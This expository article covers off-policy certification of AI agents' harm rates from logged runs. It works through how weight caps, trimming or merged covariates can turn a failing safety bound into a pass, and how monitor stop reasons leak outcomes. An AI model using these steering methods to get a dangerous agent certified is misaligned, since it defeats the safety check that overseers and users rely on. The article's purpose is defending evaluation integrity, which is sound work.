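# Fixing overlap diagnostics before seeing safety outcomes when certifying AI agents from logs

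## How an agent is certified from logged runs, and how the result can be steered

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading and editing files, running commands and deploying software. Some of its runs cause harm, such as deleting a database or leaking a password. Before a company or regulator approves a new agent for use, somebody has to estimate how often it will cause harm. An evaluator can do this without running the new agent, by taking the recorded runs of another agent, often an older version, and reweighting them to resemble what the new agent would do. The more likely the new agent is to produce a given kind of run, compared with the recorded agent, the more those runs count.

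The result depends on settings that the evaluator chooses: which runs to leave out, how much a single run may count, and which recorded features of a run enter the reweighting. An evaluator who already knows which runs ended in harm can choose, intentionally or not, settings under which the agent passes. The usual remedy comes from observational studies, where the statistician Donald Rubin urged researchers to finish the design before looking at any outcome. For agents, this means fixing the settings from the design data, which is everything in the log except the harms and whatever reveals them. A choice is outcome-blind if the evaluator makes it from the design data alone, before examining any harm.

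### Why evaluators work from logs

Certifying an agent from logs avoids having to run it and count the harms, which can be expensive and dangerous. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) gives the usual reason for avoiding such runs, which is that deploying an unverified system widely enough to measure it often costs too much. An updated driving system, for example, would need long road tests across traffic and terrain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from stored data, points out that trying a partly trained treatment rule on patients is too dangerous to consider, while records of past treatment already exist. Safety testing has both problems, since an evaluator who measures a harm rate from new runs with live tools has to let the harms happen.

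Skipping the weights and replaying the old log with the new agent's choices in place of the old ones gives wrong results, because an agent's action changes what it sees next. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this error by stopping software-engineering runs partway, rebuilding the environment and letting a different model finish, over about 900 runs in all. When the switch came early, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74–77% of cases, against 6–35% when the same model carried on. When a small model handed over early to a larger one, only about 3% of the later steps that a replay would have scored still matched the record. Predictions from the recorded runs were also wrong in all five cases where success was at stake, but this is weaker evidence than the divergence figures because five cases are very few and both models solved almost no tasks.

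Reweighting avoids this mistake because every run in the calculation really happened, from its first step to its outcome, and the evaluator changes only how much each run counts.

### One log, worked through

Suppose a company has 10,000 runs of its current agent, the logging agent, and wants to use them to certify a new one, the target agent. For simplicity, each run depends on a single decision at the start about whether to only read files, edit files, or deploy software to a live system. The logging agent picks at random, with probabilities 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. For each run, the log stores the probability with which the agent chose its action, called the logged propensity. In the same situations, the target agent would pick these actions with probabilities 0.64, 0.285 and 0.075, so it would deploy 7.5 times as often.

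A run's weight is its probability under the target agent divided by its probability under the logging agent. For a deployment run, the weight is 0.075 divided by 0.01, or 7.5.

| Kind of run | Logged runs | Logged propensity | Probability under target agent | Weight | Harms | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 8,000 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.8 | 24 | 0.3% |
| File-editing | 1,900 | 0.19 | 0.285 | 1.5 | 19 | 1.0% |
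| Deployment | 100 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 7.5 | 10 | 10.0% |

The safety outcome is whether the run ended in harm. In the raw log 53 runs did, or 0.53%, which describes the logging agent. For the target agent each harm counts at its weight:

(24 × 0.8 + 19 × 1.5 + 10 × 7.5) / 10,000 = (19.2 + 28.5 + 75) / 10,000 = 1.23%

So the same 53 harms imply more than twice the harm rate once the evaluator allows for how much more the new agent deploys.

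A certificate is a statement that an agent's harm rate is below a set limit with a stated level of confidence. Suppose the limit is 1.5% and the confidence level is 95%. The agent passes only if the upper confidence bound is below the limit, because an estimate can be low by chance. Here the estimate is 1.23%, and its standard error is calculated from the spread of the weighted outcomes. The average squared weighted harm is (24 × 0.8² + 19 × 1.5² + 10 × 7.5²) / 10,000 = 0.0621. Subtracting the squared mean, dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.249 percentage points. With the normal approximation, the one-sided 95% bound is 1.227 + 1.645 × 0.249, or about 1.64%, so the agent fails because the bound is above the limit.

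Failing to earn a certificate does not by itself mean that an agent is unsafe. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies similar certificates for claims such as "at least 99% of requests stay within budget". The evaluator fixes the budget before certification, and the procedure returns either a certificate or "inconclusive". In the example, the best single estimate is that the agent meets the limit, but the ten harmful deployment runs supply 61% of that estimate and around nine-tenths of its variance. If deployments really went wrong 14% of the time, the target agent's true harm rate would be 1.53%, over the limit, and a log with 100 deployment runs would still show ten harms or fewer about one time in six. A certificate for an agent whose true harm rate exceeds the limit is a false pass, which the bound is designed to make rare.

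The straightforward way to lower the bound is to collect more evidence. If the proportions and harm rates stayed the same, a log of about 22,500 runs would bring it down to 1.5%. Li and colleagues suggest a less demanding approach, which is to run a limited number of new trials on what the target agent does often and the log covers poorly. Both approaches require new runs, but an evaluator with a finished log has other options that don't.

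### What the weights take for granted

Weighting works only under overlap, which means that the logging agent sometimes took each action the target agent would take. In the example, overlap barely holds, because the logging agent deployed only once in a hundred runs. Had it never deployed, the log would contain no evidence about 7.5% of the target agent's behaviour. Li and colleagues use the term "audit blind spots" for regions that the target agent visits often and the log covers poorly. They note that collecting more runs from the logging agent cannot fill the gap in regions it never visits. Even when overlap holds, certification needs more runs if the overlap is weak. Bourigault and Bourigault assume a known ceiling on the weights and show, for a family of problems with rarely logged actions, that the number of runs a certificate needs grows in proportion to that ceiling.

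The other condition is no unmeasured confounding, which means that nothing missing from the record influences both what the logging agent did and whether harm followed. In the example, random choice guarantees this. Suppose instead that the logging agent deployed only after a successful rehearsal on a test server, and that nobody logged the rehearsals. The 10% harm rate, which is multiplied by the weight of 7.5, would then describe only rehearsed deployments. A target agent that deploys without rehearsing might do far worse.

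Both conditions are hard to meet with logs of real agents. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a fuller list of what weighting requires: consistent definitions of outcomes, support for the target's actions in the log, no unrecorded confounding given the logged history, and complete records of actions, probabilities and outcomes. Few logs meet all these requirements. *agent-risk* (2026), which assesses changes to agents from their recorded runs, notes that the replay and weighting methods it cites use randomised logging and that its own logs were not randomised. If an agent always takes its most likely action, that action has a propensity of 1 and every alternative has a propensity of 0, so weighting cannot evaluate the alternatives however many runs the log holds.

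Small differences between the agents can also produce extreme weights over a long run. A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at every step, as Levine and colleagues set out, and *The Certification Exponent* (2026) describes the same calculation for a team that wants to certify a new dialogue system from the deployed system's conversations. If the target agent is 1.1 times as likely as the logging agent to take each of fifty steps, the run's weight is about 117; if it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is about 0.005. Gonuguntla makes this point about the 50-step coding runs, and adds that when actions are free text, the logging agent gives almost no probability to most of what another model would write.

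Even the propensities are unreliable. Many different strings can lead to the same executed command, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls it intractable to add up all their probabilities. Its weighting baselines therefore use the probability of one standard wording of each action as a proxy. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran into a related problem when they compared a model with a clone of itself. Every weight should have been 1, but the recomputed probabilities were so unreliable that the effective sample size was only 26% of the log's actual size.

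An evaluator of real agents rarely has clean weights like 0.8, 1.5 and 7.5. More often, the evaluator estimates the weights from recorded features and finds that a few are enormous. The settings exist because the evaluator has to handle those few somehow.

### The effective sample size

Evaluators commonly gauge the harm from uneven weights by computing the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Landesberg and Narayan monitor it in this form. It equals the number of runs when the weights are equal and shrinks as a few runs come to dominate. In the example, the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to 15,020, so the effective sample size is 100,000,000 / 15,020, or about 6,658. Evaluators usually take this to mean that the log is as informative as 6,658 equally weighted runs.

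This interpretation overstates how informative the log is about harm. A plain count over 6,658 runs of the target agent itself, with the same harm rate of 1.23%, would have an upper bound of 1.45%, and the agent would pass. The true bound from the log is 1.64%, so for measuring harm the log is only as informative as about 1,960 direct runs. The gap arises because the formula uses weights but not outcomes, and so doesn't account for the harms clustering in the runs with the largest weights. Leaving out outcomes also makes the formula attractive for outcome-blind work, since an evaluator can compute it without seeing any harms.

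Clustering of this kind is probably common in safety logs, because a cautious logging agent rarely takes dangerous actions. When a bolder agent comes up for certification, those actions are the ones with large weights.

### Three changes that turn the fail into a pass

A specification is one complete set of choices about weights, exclusions and features. The calculation above used every run, every weight at its full size and all three kinds of run. Each specification below changes one of those choices, and each can be reasonably defended.

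The evaluator might set a weight cap, reducing any larger weight to the cap, on the grounds that no single run should count for too much. With a cap of 5, the ten deployment harms contribute 50 instead of 75, and the estimate falls to 97.7 / 10,000, or 0.98%, with a bound of 1.27%. This amounts to assuming that the target agent deploys in 5% of its runs and that the other 2.5% of its behaviour is harmless. A cap on a count of harms can only lower the estimate. Rescaling the capped weights to average 1 again raises the estimate only to 1.00% and the bound to 1.30%.

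The evaluator might instead trim, which means dropping runs or tasks where overlap is poor, and would probably drop the hundred runs with weight 7.5. The weights of the remaining 9,900 runs sum to 9,250, so the estimate is 47.7 / 9,250, or 0.52%, with a bound of 0.65%. This is a good estimate of how the target agent behaves when it isn't deploying. The dropped share, the fraction of the target agent's behaviour that trimming removes from the certificate, is 7.5%, although the evaluator has dropped only 1% of the log. The agent would fail certification if that 7.5% were counted at its worst, but a certificate that reports only the trimmed bound leaves it out.

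The hardest change to notice is one to the covariate set, the recorded features that the evaluator uses to estimate the weights or check balance. Suppose the evaluator includes whether a run wrote anything but not what it wrote to. Editing and deployment runs then share one feature value. The logging agent produces it with probability 0.20 and the target agent with probability 0.36, so all 2,000 of these runs get the weight 1.8. The estimate is (24 × 0.8 + 29 × 1.8) / 10,000, or 0.71%, with a bound of 0.89%. The evaluator hasn't dropped any runs or capped any weights, but deployments are 5% of the merged group in the log and 21% under the target agent, and the shared weight can't reflect that difference. The evaluator has created unmeasured confounding by discarding a feature that the log contained.

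| Specification | Weighted harm rate | 95% upper bound | Result | Effective sample size | Passes with how many harms in the 100 deployment runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs, full weights | 1.23% | 1.64% | fail | 6,658 | up to 8 |
| Weights capped at 5 | 0.98% | 1.27% | pass | 7,992 | up to 13 |
| Deployment runs dropped | 0.52% | 0.65% | pass | 9,107 | all 100 |
| Editing and deployment merged | 0.71% | 0.89% | pass | 8,621 | up to 40 |

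The last column shows how many deployments could end in harm before the agent failed, with the other harms held fixed. The specifications differ more in this column than in their bounds. The cap loosens the test somewhat. Merging would pass an agent with 40 harms in 100 deployments, whose harm rate under the full weights is 3.48%, more than twice the limit. Trimming would pass the agent even if every deployment in the log had ended in harm.

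Each change also raises the effective sample size, because it removes or shrinks the largest weights. An evaluator who watches this diagnostic will see each step towards a pass as an improvement in the quality of the evidence, and can report it that way without saying anything false. A rise in effective sample size doesn't always come with a fall in the estimated harm rate. If the heavily weighted runs had been harmless, dropping them would have raised both. Here the estimated harm rate falls because the harmful runs are of a kind the logging agent rarely produced, so they carry the largest weights.

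In one real case, the diagnostic improved but the estimates stayed bad. Landesberg and Narayan compared five versions of a chat system on 4,961 prompts, with a strong model's grades as the reference. The raw weights gave an effective sample size below 1% of the log, and a method for stabilising them raised it above 80%. Landesberg and Narayan expected the stabilised weights to work, but the weighted estimates ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The outcome was answer quality, not harm, and the weights came from the unreliable probabilities described above, so the figure does not carry over directly to agents.

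Their explanation is coverage: the log seldom contained the kind of answer that the other systems would typically give. They derive a floor for the standard error of any estimate built on importance-weighted outcomes. If a region makes up a share α of the target's behaviour and a share β of the log's, and the outcomes there have standard deviation of at least σ, the standard error over n runs is at least

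σ × α / √(β × n)

and larger still if the weights vary within the region. For deployment runs in the example, α is 0.075, β is 0.01 and σ is 0.3 (the standard deviation of an event with probability 10%). The floor is 0.3 × 0.075 / √100, or 0.225 percentage points, out of a total standard error of 0.249. So nearly all the uncertainty comes from having watched only a hundred deployments, and no cleverness with weights can remove it. The capped estimate has a standard error of 0.175 points, which is under the floor. It gets there by estimating a different quantity.

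The normal approximation is unreliable when ten runs account for most of the estimate, but a stricter bound still leaves room for steering. Bourigault and Bourigault use the empirical Bernstein bound, which holds at any sample size and adds a penalty proportional to the largest possible weight. At 95% confidence, it is 2.55% for the full weights. The cap of 5 no longer gets the agent certified, with a bound of 1.88%, but trimming (0.88%), merging (1.15%) and a cap of 3 (1.37%) still do. The evaluator can also choose which bound to use.

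### Forking paths

The evaluator described so far could be a cheat who tries settings until one works. An honest evaluator who tries a single setting is more troublesome. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses this second kind of person in the context of psychology experiments, with particular concern for researchers who heard "you had many possible comparisons" as an accusation of fraud.

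Their definition uses y for the data, φ for all the choices about exclusion, coding and analysis, and T for the resulting test. A researcher who fixes φ beforehand computes T(y; φ). Another might compute the test under many values of φ and report the best result. A third computes only one test, T(y; φ(y)), but the choices depend on the data, so different data would have led to a different test. Forking paths are the many reasonable analyses that this third researcher could have run, even with no intention to cheat.

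One of Gelman and Loken's cases closely resembles the agent log. A 2013 study reported that women at peak fertility were three times likelier than other women to wear red or pink. The researchers had applied their exclusion rules inconsistently, and in one sample they kept 9 of 24 women who did not meet the stated criterion. They had also merged red with pink, although Gelman and Loken observe that a result for red or pink alone would have fit the theory just as well. Excluding women corresponds to trimming the log, and merging colours corresponds to merging kinds of run. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers were not fishing for a result, but object that each choice seemed like the only sensible one once the data were in view.

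The worry applies to trimming and capping even if they count as data preparation rather than analysis. Gelman rejected that distinction in a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), arguing that the researcher's choices at either stage create forking paths.

An honest evaluator computes a bound of 1.64% from the log, looks for what is driving it, and finds ten harms among a hundred runs with weight 7.5. The evaluator decides that a hundred runs are too few for judging deployments and trims them, which is ordinary practice where overlap is poor. The effective sample size rises to 9,107, the bound falls to 0.65%, and the agent passes.

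If only two of the hundred deployments had gone wrong, the same evaluator probably wouldn't have trimmed, because the full-weight bound would have been 0.84%, leaving no reason to investigate. The agent would then have passed with every run included, whereas in the actual log it passes with deployments excluded. In either case, the evaluator reports one specification and can defend it. But the evaluator is in effect following the rule "keep the deployment runs unless they make the agent fail", and as long as the other runs look as they do here, that rule passes the agent whatever happens in deployment. The certificate's 95% confidence level applies only to a rule that treats every possible log alike, so it does not apply to this one.

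Deliberate search is easier to correct for, at least in principle, because the candidates tried can be counted. If an evaluator has K candidates, Bourigault and Bourigault divide the permitted error among them, and the required log size grows only with the logarithm of K. They also warn that declaring success whenever any one of several certificate methods succeeds needs a similar correction. An evaluator who disclosed trying the four specifications in the table could compute each bound at 98.75% confidence instead of 95%.

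Correcting for the number of attempts does little to help. The three passing bounds move to 1.37%, 0.70% and 0.95%, all still below the limit. The correction guards against luck, which is only a small part of the problem here. The cap, the trim and the merger each replace the target agent's harm rate with a lower number, and the correction only widens the interval around that number. With forking paths, there is no count of attempts to correct for, because the evaluator ran one analysis and would have run the others only if the log had been different.

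Gelman and Loken anticipate two replies to this argument. First, a researcher can insist that the choices would have been the same whatever the data. They find this implausible and ask why nobody wrote the plan down in advance. For a certificate, a specification dated before anyone saw the harms would settle the question. Second, a researcher can concede that other data would have led to another analysis but stand by the findings anyway. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this as exploratory science, but think the researcher must then give up the p-value. An evaluator can't give up the stated confidence so easily, because it is most of what a certificate contains.

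They also acknowledge that the problem would be small given large real differences, large samples and little noise. The example has ten thousand runs, but its verdict depends on only a hundred of them.

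## What blindness to outcomes guarantees and what it does not

An observational study compares people who happened to receive a treatment with people who didn't. To make the two groups comparable, the researcher matches or reweights them and drops people who have no counterpart in the other group. An evaluator faces much the same choices with an agent log. Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, argues that the researcher should make all these choices before seeing any outcome. He defines design as all the thinking, collecting, organising and analysing done before that point, including writing the plan for the main analysis. Rubin also argued this in a 2007 article, though he concedes that most of his own work on matching before the mid-1990s did not emphasise it.

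Once the data set looks large enough, Rubin has the researcher strip the outcomes from the file. The researcher then asks who decided on treatment, what they knew, whether the file records it well, and whether enough treated and untreated people resemble each other. If not, Rubin usually advises giving up on that data set for that question. In a marketing study he describes, sales representatives had visited 100,000 doctors and not visited another 150,000. When the researchers sorted the doctors by their propensity to receive a visit, the two highest bins contained only visited doctors and the four lowest contained none. Rubin drew no conclusions about the doctors in those six bins. Someone evaluating an AI agent can likewise find that the log can't support a certificate, without knowing whether the agent would have passed.

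Rubin gave his reason earlier, in *Using Propensity Scores to Help Design Observational Studies* (2001), while working on the tobacco litigation. A researcher who tries hundreds of designs and sees the answer from each could exploit chance variation and keep the design with the answer they want. If the researcher balances the groups on recorded features alone, they have no answers to choose between, so repeated attempts "do not bias" the estimate.

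The US General Accounting Office worked this way when it compared breast-conserving surgery with mastectomy in about five thousand recorded cases. Its analysts removed the survival data, used about twenty features to estimate each woman's propensity for one operation or the other, and sorted the women into five groups. Where a group was less balanced than a randomised experiment would have been, they added terms to the model and tried again. The survival results broadly agreed with those of six randomised trials. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because Rubin describes the procedure from memory, more than fifteen years later, and the final report left out the balance tables, so a reader can't tell how many attempts the analysts made.

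### Why a blind choice needs no correction

Rubin's reason can be turned into a short proof, which also shows what it depends on. Write D for the design data and α for the permitted error, which is 5% for a 95% certificate. Each specification s estimates some quantity θ_s and produces an upper bound U_s from the design data and the outcomes. Suppose that every specification on offer satisfies

P(θ_s ≤ U_s | D) ≥ 1 − α

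for every possible D. The evaluator studies D for as long as they like and picks a specification ŝ. For any given D, ŝ is a single specification, because nothing but D went into the choice. The inequality therefore applies to it:

P(θ_ŝ ≤ U_ŝ | D) ≥ 1 − α

The probability is still at least 1 − α after averaging over all the logs that might have arisen. This bound doesn't depend on the number of specifications, so the evaluator can try any number of them without a correction. If the evaluator has seen the outcomes, ŝ can vary even when D stays the same, so the proof fails.

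Posch and Proschan (2012), in *Unplanned adaptations before breaking the blind*, apply the same reasoning to clinical trials that have to be changed partway through. A false pass corresponds to a type I error in a trial, which is concluding that a treatment works when it doesn't. They show that an unplanned change is safe if, for every change the investigators might have made, the final test keeps its error rate at α given the data that prompted the change. An average error rate of α across the possible changes isn't enough.

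Clinical trials use a different kind of blinding from Rubin's. Trial staff see all patients' outcomes pooled together but don't know who received which treatment, whereas an evaluator using a log with the outcomes removed knows what the agent did but not what happened as a result. Neither can match actions to outcomes, so evidence from trials supports the general argument for blinding more than it supports any particular practice with logs.

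That evidence is fairly good. *Adaptive clinical trial designs with blinded selection of binary composite endpoints* (2022) reports simulations in which investigators used interim data to choose which outcome the trial would test. The error rate stayed under control when they chose from blinded data, but it rose when they chose from unblinded data and then ran a conventional test, with little or no gain in power. Żebrowska, Posch and Magirr list several other settings in which blinded changes needed no adjusted analysis. According to *Clinical trials impacted by the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), the European and US drug agencies also worry less about inflated error when a change is based on blinded data.

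### Bounds that hold only on average

The proof requires a bound that holds for every set of design data, and many bounds don't. The usual 95% bound is guaranteed only on average over the logs that might have arisen, whose weights differ. It can fail more than 5% of the time for some sets of weights and less for others, as long as the average is 5%.

An evaluator who has not seen the outcomes can still raise the false-pass rate by choosing which bound to use. Suppose bound A passes a bad agent 8% of the time on half of all possible logs and 2% of the time on the other half, while bound B does the reverse. Each bound has a false-pass rate of 5%. If the evaluator can tell from the weights which half a log belongs to and always uses the more lenient bound, the rate rises to 8%. Posch and Proschan describe an equivalent trick for trials, in which the analyst keeps the planned test when it is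 lenient and switches when it is strict. They expect the gain in a large trial to be tiny, because the commonly used tests give nearly the same results.

*Some Notes on Blinded Sample Size Re-Estimation* (Glimm and Läuter, 2013) measures how much a blinded look at the data can unintentionally raise the error rate. In its simulated trials, an investigator looked at the overall spread of the first two observations, took two more if the spread was large, then ran an ordinary test at the 5% level. Over ten million trials, the error rate was 5.42%. All the excess came from the trials that continued, which had a rate of 5.53%, compared with 5.00% for those that stopped early. With five observations at each stage, the overall rate fell to 5.08%, so the inflation in this setting is real but tiny.

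This effect can be larger with weighted logs. The worked example used the unnormalised estimate, which divides by the number of runs. Suppose every run has the same probability h of harm, whatever the agent does. For a given set of weights, the estimate then averages h times the mean weight. The mean weight averages 1 over all possible logs, but it can be higher or lower in a particular log or part of one. If the evaluator picks a part where it is 0.92, the estimated harm rate is on average 8% below h.

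Suppose the target agent uses a certain tool in 20% of runs and the logging agent uses it in 1%. Tool runs then have a weight of 20 and other runs about 0.81. The log consists of twenty batches of 2,000 runs, and the evaluator could defend any batch as the most representative. A batch contains 20 tool runs on average, but the chance that at least one of the twenty batches contains 12 or fewer is slightly better than even. With 12 tool runs, the mean weight is 0.92. If the agent's true harm rate is just over a limit of 20%, the estimate from this batch centres on 18.5%, and by the normal approximation the agent passes about 21% of the time.

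When the harm rate and the limit are both 1%, the same batch gives a false pass only about 7% of the time, although the approximation is rough with so few harms. When harm is rare and the recorded features barely predict it, most of the chance variation lies in the outcomes, which the evaluator can't see. The better the design data predict harm, the more a blind evaluator can gain by choosing among subsets.

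The best-known remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which cancels the error in the example with equal harm rates. However, *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) explains that this self-normalised estimate is biased, and that its variance is hard to bound because the shared denominator makes all the runs depend on one another. The estimate also goes wrong when the log misses part of what the target agent does, since the weights then no longer average 1. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that a learning system can then raise its estimated reward by shifting probability away from the logged data, which shrinks the denominator.

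Normalising also removes only part of the error when some actions are more dangerous than others. In the batch with 12 tool runs, those runs get 13% of the total weight instead of 20%. If the harm rate is 50% with the tool and 12.5% without it, the true rate is still 20%, but the unnormalised estimate averages 16.0% and the normalised one averages 17.4%.

Another remedy uses the fact that the expected weight is known to be 1. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) subtracts a multiple of the gap between the observed mean weight and 1, and the estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator sets the multiple in advance. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) derives an algebraically equivalent correction by starting from the choice of denominator.

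When there are only a few kinds of run, the evaluator can use a simpler fix: calculate the harm rate separately for tool runs and other runs, then combine the two rates in the target agent's known proportions, 20% and 80%. Even in the unlucky batch, the estimate again centres on 20%, but its interval is wide because it relies on only 12 tool runs. Rubin's subclasses work similarly.

The evaluator could also use a stricter blind by selecting tasks before seeing which actions the logging agent took. Selecting runs after seeing the actions can favour low weights. Selecting tasks by their descriptions and the two agents' probabilities can't, because the weight for any single task averages 1 over the actions the logging agent might have taken, provided there is overlap.

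If the choice must depend on the realised weights, the evaluator should at least write the rule down first, so that its effect on the error rate can be worked out. Morgan and Rubin (2012) let experimenters discard an unbalanced random allocation and draw another, but only if they have defined imbalance precisely in advance. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) makes a similar distinction for trials. Investigators can change a design midway if they wrote the rule for the change beforehand and it uses only the information available by then. An unplanned change made after seeing unblinded results alters the meaning of the later analysis.

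### Choices with a predictable direction

Even a bound that holds for every set of weights covers only θ_ŝ, the quantity that the chosen specification estimates. But the certificate is about θ, the target agent's actual harm rate. If θ_ŝ is lower than θ, a dangerous agent can pass even though the bound on θ_ŝ is valid.

An evaluator can make θ_ŝ low without seeing any outcomes. Anyone who works with agents knows that deleting files is riskier than reading them, so an evaluator who wants the agent to pass can look for a defensible reason to drop the deletion runs or shrink their weights, and can be fairly sure that the estimate will fall. An evaluator without that motive may also lower θ_ŝ, because the rare actions with extreme weights are often the dangerous ones.

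Rubin's argument offers little protection here because it is about comparisons between groups. He writes that a properly run randomised trial cannot give an answer that systematically favours treatment over control. Both groups go through the same exclusions, so dropping the sickest patients lowers the death rate in both. A certificate compares a single group with a fixed limit, so dropping the riskiest cases lowers the measured rate but not the limit.

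In one of Rubin's examples, researchers designing a comparison of Swedish hospitals that treated many or few patients with cancer of the upper stomach started with 158 patients and left out the eight aged 85 or over. They hadn't looked at survival, but they expected these patients to die fairly soon wherever they were treated and so to add only noise. That is sensible for a comparison, but if a hospital had to certify that its death rate was below a limit, the same blind exclusion would remove some of the patients most likely to die.

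The evaluator can repair the certificate by adding an allowance. Suppose it is possible to show, without using outcomes, that specification s understates the true harm rate by at most b_s. Then

P(θ ≤ U_ŝ + b_ŝ | D) ≥ 1 − α

and the certificate covers the right quantity again. The allowance can be large, and for some choices it will be large enough to stop any agent from passing. The evaluator can also narrow the claim, so that the certificate openly covers only part of what the agent does.

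An evaluator can also test a specification on simulated outcomes. *The Statistical Compass* points out that trial designers can simulate a design under optimistic, null and harmful scenarios before enrolling the first patient. Similarly, an evaluator can take a log with the outcomes removed and add made-up harms, chosen so that the target agent's true rate of harm is well over the limit and most of the danger lies in actions the logging agent rarely took. If the specification passes many of these simulated agents, it is a bad one, and the evaluator can discover this before seeing any real outcomes. The check works only for the kinds of danger that somebody thought to simulate, so the agent's developer shouldn't be the only one choosing the scenarios.

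### Leakage from the rest of the log

Deleting the column that records harm doesn't make an evaluator blind if other columns contain the same information. Posch and Proschan give an extreme example from medicine. An unscrupulous investigator, supposedly blind to treatment, examines data on deaths, serious AIDS events and the level of the experimental drug in each patient's blood. The drug level shows who received the drug, so the investigator can test whichever of the other two outcomes looks better for the drug.

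Leaks in an agent log usually come from the record of the run, which can reveal the outcome. A run may be short because someone stopped it. The stop reason may be "aborted by monitor". The error text may mention a missing database, and later steps may show the agent trying to restore a backup.

Leaks of this kind can distort a certificate even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose 150 of 10,000 runs ended in harm, and every run has a weight of 1. A monitor aborted 120 of the harmful runs and 100 harmless ones. The evaluator, who can see the stop reasons but not the harms, drops all 220 aborted runs as incomplete. The harm rate falls from 1.5% to 0.31% (30 of 9,780 runs). In the proof, the stop reason has become part of D. More than half of the aborted runs were harmful, so a bound that treats the remaining runs as typical doesn't hold given D.

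Sharing only summaries doesn't reliably keep people blind to outcomes. Posch and Proschan note that the correlation between drug level and each outcome doesn't identify individual patients but does show which outcome has the larger test statistic. For an agent log, the share of aborted runs kept by each trimming rule would be just as revealing.

A cautious rule is to use only what existed before the agent's first action, such as the task description, available tools and permissions. This fits Rubin's definition of a covariate as a variable that takes the same value whichever treatment a person receives. He doesn't always apply that standard to design. In the Swedish study, many patients moved to a different type of hospital after diagnosis, and the design used these moves while survival stayed hidden. Rubin had earlier called the status of variables measured after treatment "rather ambiguous".

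The cautious rule is hard to follow with agents that take many steps, because a run's weight depends on every action in it. A program could calculate the weights and pass on nothing else from the later steps, but the weights can still reveal outcomes. If the target agent is 0.9 times as likely as the logging agent to take each step, a run that stops after 5 steps has a weight of 0.59, compared with the 0.005 calculated earlier for 50 steps. If a monitor stops harmful runs early, those runs will have the largest weights. An evaluator who caps or trims large weights would then be removing harm from the estimate without knowing it.

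Glimm and Läuter found a similar problem in trials that test whether a new treatment is worse than an old one by no more than a set margin. The investigators decide how many more patients to recruit by looking only at the spread of the pooled data. But the spread depends partly on the difference between the two groups, so the result influences the sample size even though nobody sees it. Depending on the sign of the margin, the test becomes too lenient or too strict, and the error persists in larger samples. Glimm and Läuter conclude that blinded sample size re-estimation is not acceptable for confirmatory trials of this type. A certificate also compares a result with a preset margin, so their finding is a better guide to certification than the tiny errors in ordinary trials.

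### Several criteria, one log

A log often has to support several certificates, for example one for deleted data and one for leaked passwords. Once the evaluator has examined the deletions, the evaluator is no longer blind to the password leaks, because the same runs often go wrong in more than one way. Suppose 90 runs leaked a password and 60 of these also deleted data. If the evaluator sets aside the deletion incidents as unusual before designing the second certificate, this removes two-thirds of the password leaks, even though nobody has looked at the leaks yet.

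The evaluator must fix the specifications for every criterion before seeing the outcomes for any of them. If approval requires the agent to meet every limit, each certificate can keep its 95% level without a correction for multiple testing. An agent that breaks a limit can be approved only if the certificate for that limit wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. A correction is needed if the evaluator can choose which criteria to report after seeing the outcomes.

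When a company uses one log to certify a series of new agents, the people who did the work know which runs ended in harm after the first certificate, so they can't be blind to outcomes for the second agent. The company can bring in people who haven't seen the outcomes, collect new runs, or write a rule at the start that determines the specification for every later agent.

### Protection that works without blindness

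Outsiders can't easily verify that an evaluator never looked. Some protections work even if the evaluator has seen everything.

Trying more specifications raises the chance that at least one will wrongly pass an unsafe agent. If an agent is just over the limit and each specification has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance of at least one false pass in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Specifications applied to the same log tend to err together, so the real chance is usually lower, but nobody knows by how much.

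The evaluator can declare a menu of K specifications in advance and split the permitted error between them, as Bourigault and Bourigault do. The chance that at least one bound fails is then at most K × α/K = α, however closely the specifications are related. The evaluator can look at all the results and report the most favourable one. In exchange, every bound sits further above its estimate:

| Specifications on the menu | Chance of a false pass without correction, if independent | Error allowed for each | Width of the margin compared with one specification | Runs needed to restore the original margin |
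|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 1.00 | 1.0 times |
| 5 | 23% | 1% | 1.41 | 2.0 times |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 1.71 | 2.9 times |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 0.017% | 2.18 | 4.8 times |

The last two columns use the normal approximation, which becomes less reliable as the permitted error shrinks. A menu of 300 is plausible, since five trimming rules, six weight caps and ten covariate sets produce that many combinations. A blind evaluator wouldn't need the correction. The correction doesn't help if, as in the worked example, a specification on the menu estimates something lower than the true harm rate.

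A stricter rule requires the agent to pass under every specification on the menu, each at the ordinary 95% level. This rule needs no correction for the size of the menu, and it is valid if at least one specification has a bound that covers the true harm rate with 95% probability. An agent over the limit would have to pass under that specification too, which happens at most 5% of the time. Nobody has to know which specification is valid, but it must be on the menu whatever the outcomes turn out to be, so the menu needs to be complete before anyone sees them. If the evaluator uses the design data to draw up the menu, the valid bound must also have 95% coverage conditional on those data, for the same reason as before.

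Requiring an agent to pass every specification can reject many safe agents. If a safe agent has an 80% chance of passing each of twenty specifications, its chance of passing all of them is 80% when the results always agree and about 1% when they are independent. A single very imprecise specification can block every agent. Whoever writes the menu of specifications can block certification by adding one that almost no agent passes, or make it easier by leaving out the only valid one.

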